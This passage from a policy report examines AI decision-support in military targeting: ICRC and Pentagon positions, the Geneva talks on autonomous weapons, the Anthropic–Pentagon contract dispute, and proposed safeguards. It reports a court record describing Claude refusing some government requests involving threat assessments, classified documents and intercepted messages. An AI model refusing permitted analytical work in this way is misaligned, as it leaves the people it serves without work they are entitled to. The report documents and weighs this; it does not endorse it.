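The ICRC holds that a human must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether the object is a military objective. It argues that the law binds people, not machines, and that people remain accountable for what they decide. An officer may still use a computer. Some countries already calculate expected civilian casualties by computer, and their commanders treat the result as one source of information about whether an attack is proportionate. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* gives the general rule that AI should support human decisions "rather than impair or replace" them.

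Article 57 can also be read as requiring adequate verification without prescribing how to do it. Commanders rely on radar they could not build and on analysts they have never met. A reasonable commander could similarly rely on a program with a good record on a particular kind of target, and making him redo its work might only add delay and new mistakes. Existing law leaves some room for this view. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in preparing them. Wood and colleagues, who list many objections to decision-support software, also cite a defence of deferring to it under certain conditions.

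The two views often lead to the same answer. Neither would excuse an officer who accepts a recommendation without knowing how often the software is wrong, because a reasonable commander needs some grounds for relying on it. They differ when a program has proved accurate but nobody can explain its conclusions. The second view then has a strong argument, because if the program wrongly marked half as many houses as the best analysts did, insisting on the analysts' judgement would probably kill more civilians. A supporter of the ICRC's view could reply that an officer can give the program's finding great weight and still make the decision himself.

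This disagreement is mostly theoretical for now, though, when a place's purpose is in doubt, because nobody has published a record good enough for a reasonable commander to rely on. Even a good record might not last. The ICRC notes that training data can quickly lose its value once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

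The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people sometimes read it that way. It permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once activated, but most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgement vary, so the crew of a ship under missile attack may do little more than switch on an automatic gun.

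The 2023 version was apparently still in force in September 2026, when Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) cited it as current policy. The Pentagon has meanwhile been encouraging more automation. Its 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around what AI can do. In April, Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have an autonomous warfare command, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Neither step by itself changes what the directive requires.

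The directive may not apply to software that only proposes targets, because such software is not a weapon. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same type of software could either control a weapon or support a person's targeting decisions. If the program that labelled the farmhouse sent its output straight to an armed drone, which then attacked, the program and drone together would form an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would normally have to review it. If the program sent the same output to an officer who accepts nearly everything, there would be no such review, although the farmhouse would be about as likely to be bombed.

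It makes sense to treat the two arrangements differently if the officer actually refuses bad recommendations. If he never refuses, he is arguably not exercising an appropriate level of judgement. But the directive mainly governs how the military designs, tests and uses weapons, and a Tomahawk missile could satisfy it even if someone had chosen its target badly. Other rules still apply to the choice of target, including the law of war and the Joint Chiefs' ban on approving risks to civilians by a purely numerical process.

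Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", as Lyngaas reports. The claim that humans make decisions is true even of the attack on the Minab school if a person formally approved it.

### Two more years in Geneva

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a similar limit. They concern weapons that select and attack targets without anyone having to approve the strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A treaty on such weapons would therefore probably not cover Maven or the Gospel as their operators describe them.

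The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. It sets out what an international agreement might contain, including human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. The experts did not decide whether such an agreement should be binding. The group's Dutch chair called the report "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate welcomed it but complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted states to choose their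 own methods of human control.

An earlier omission matters more for geographic targets. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. By July 2026 the experts had dropped this restriction. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked them to restore it. The ICRC argued that an object that is military only because of its use, purpose or location may be civilian again by the time of the attack. For example, a bus might carry soldiers for a while and then return to ordinary passengers.

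Nearly all the places that analysts identify through pattern-of-life analysis are in this riskier category. A farmhouse may hold weapons only temporarily, and a ford matters only while troops are crossing it. Restoring the restriction would have kept autonomous weapons from attacking such places, but software could still have proposed them to a person as targets. The chair's summary of the report that the experts adopted in September mentions no such restriction.

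The convention's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. They finished early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the states used "develop" instead.

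UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in October. Binding rules before the end of 2028 now look unlikely.

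For decision-support software, the ICRC relies mainly on existing law. It says states should carry out legal reviews of AI that affects how they use weapons, as well as AI built into weapons. Reviewers could check what a program does when its sources conflict, before any officer has to depend on it.

### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Like lawyers and diplomats, Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had added to Maven, tried to limit automated attacks. It did so by contract, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic set the second limit because it considers current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

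The Pentagon said it worried that Claude might not work when a commander needed it. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. An intelligence analyst could reasonably object to software that refuses to read violent messages. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work but kept the two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the Pentagon's doubts.

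In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that a designation under one law was unlawful. That law defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage government systems.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic under a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her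 colleagues had stretched the meaning of "manipulate".

After the ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. Other federal agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The August ruling against the other designation seemed to remain in effect.

The courts were not deciding whether Claude can safely choose targets. Anthropic's argument about reliability may well be right, but it concerns attacks without human involvement. Lyngaas reports that Claude was helping to flag potential targets for commanders in the Iran war, and Anthropic's second restriction, as reported, would not have prevented that. "All lawful uses" also does little to limit such work, because so little law covers AI in targeting. If a supplier cannot set stricter limits in its contract, the Pentagon will mostly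 decide for itself how much human judgement is enough.

### The approval button

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but not pass laws, discussed the effect of AI on targeting. Military Times reports that the hearing began with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 two young men fired a machine gun from a car near an American patrol. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

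Ellison noticed something a drone overhead would almost certainly have missed. He also took a serious risk with his soldiers' lives, and another squad leader might have fired. The story shows the value of information that contradicts the obvious interpretation, and of an officer free to act on it.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that the approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control". A person supervising several systems may have too little time or information to recognise a bad recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus more on how a system fails and less on how autonomous it is. He warned that a small change in the input to statistical software can produce a very different answer, and that it may be hard to work out afterwards how the software reached it.

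Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for everything. He said it can help verify intelligence, and that people set the rules under which it works. If commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software operates within that limit. Checking its recommendations more carefully would not change the limit of 20 civilian deaths that Israeli officers reportedly worked under in Gaza.

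### Four safeguards

The witnesses proposed several remedies, including records that investigators can trace and tests under realistic time pressure. The table compares four possible safeguards for software that proposes places as targets.

| Safeguard | Error it is best at exposing | How staff could comply without much benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | An old or unsupported claim about a building | Paste the same explanation into every file | Staff time |
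| Minimum review time | A mistake that anyone would notice on a second look | Wait until the time is up | Some moving targets escape |
| Independent second source | A false report that several systems repeat | Count a copy of the first source | Delay, and real targets with only one source |
| Published error rates | Software that performs badly on some kinds of target | Report one average for everything | Ground checks, and some help to the enemy |

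If staff recorded their reasons, investigators could at least find out what happened. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the Minab school as a target. The Pentagon may not always be able to answer such questions. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had played a part. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the hearing that the Pentagon should add this information to the annual civilian casualty reports it already owes Congress. This would take little effort, though a note that staff used AI would not explain why they believed its output.

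A useful record would state what evidence supported the claim about the building, how old the evidence was, and what the officer checked himself. He would have to write it before the attack, because it is easy to think of good reasons afterwards. It would also be of little use if the software wrote the reasons and he only signed them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to an identified legal person and having a computer check, at the time of each action, whether the system has the authority to take it. This could show who was responsible for a recommendation, but an authorised system could still mistake a clinic for a barracks.

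A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but reviewers can easily waste it. At 30 minutes per target, reviewing the 344 targets a day that the United States claimed in Iran would take 172 hours, or 15 people on twelve-hour shifts. Reviewing the 5,000 that Maven can process in a day would take 209 people. A headquarters could staff the first but might object to the second. It would then have to propose fewer targets, which may be the rule's most useful effect. A 30-minute review would be absurd for a missile launcher about to drive away, but it is much easier to justify for a building.

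An independent second source is probably the best protection before a strike, because it can show that the first was wrong. A rule could require the officer looking at the farmhouse to have one piece of evidence that the program had not used and that did not come from the same informant or phone. But such evidence may not exist for many real weapons stores, and a commander under attack from one will not want to wait for it. Staff under pressure might also accept a very weak report just to satisfy the rule.

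Published error rates would help officers judge when they need that second source. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of "all these 1000s of strikes". The Pentagon could estimate the error rate from a random sample. If investigators examined 300 targets chosen at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. They would need reliable evidence of what each place had been, and gathering it would take most of the effort.

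A single average could still be dangerously misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program proposes 900 radars and missile launchers, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 houses, of which 20% are wrong. Its overall error rate is 2.9%, which might persuade an officer to accept a house that has a one in five chance of being harmless. Publishing separate rates for objects that are military by nature and places that are military only by use would prevent this. An enemy could use the figures to learn, for example, which disguises work, so the Pentagon might reasonably give the most detailed figures only to its own officers and to Congress.

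Armed forces could also combine the safeguards and vary them by type of target. A radar that is transmitting might need only a quick check, while a house or a school building would need a second source and a recent confirmation of its use. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that Congress write protections for military AI into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Pentagon could adopt most of these safeguards on its own authority, as it did when it issued Directive 3000.09.
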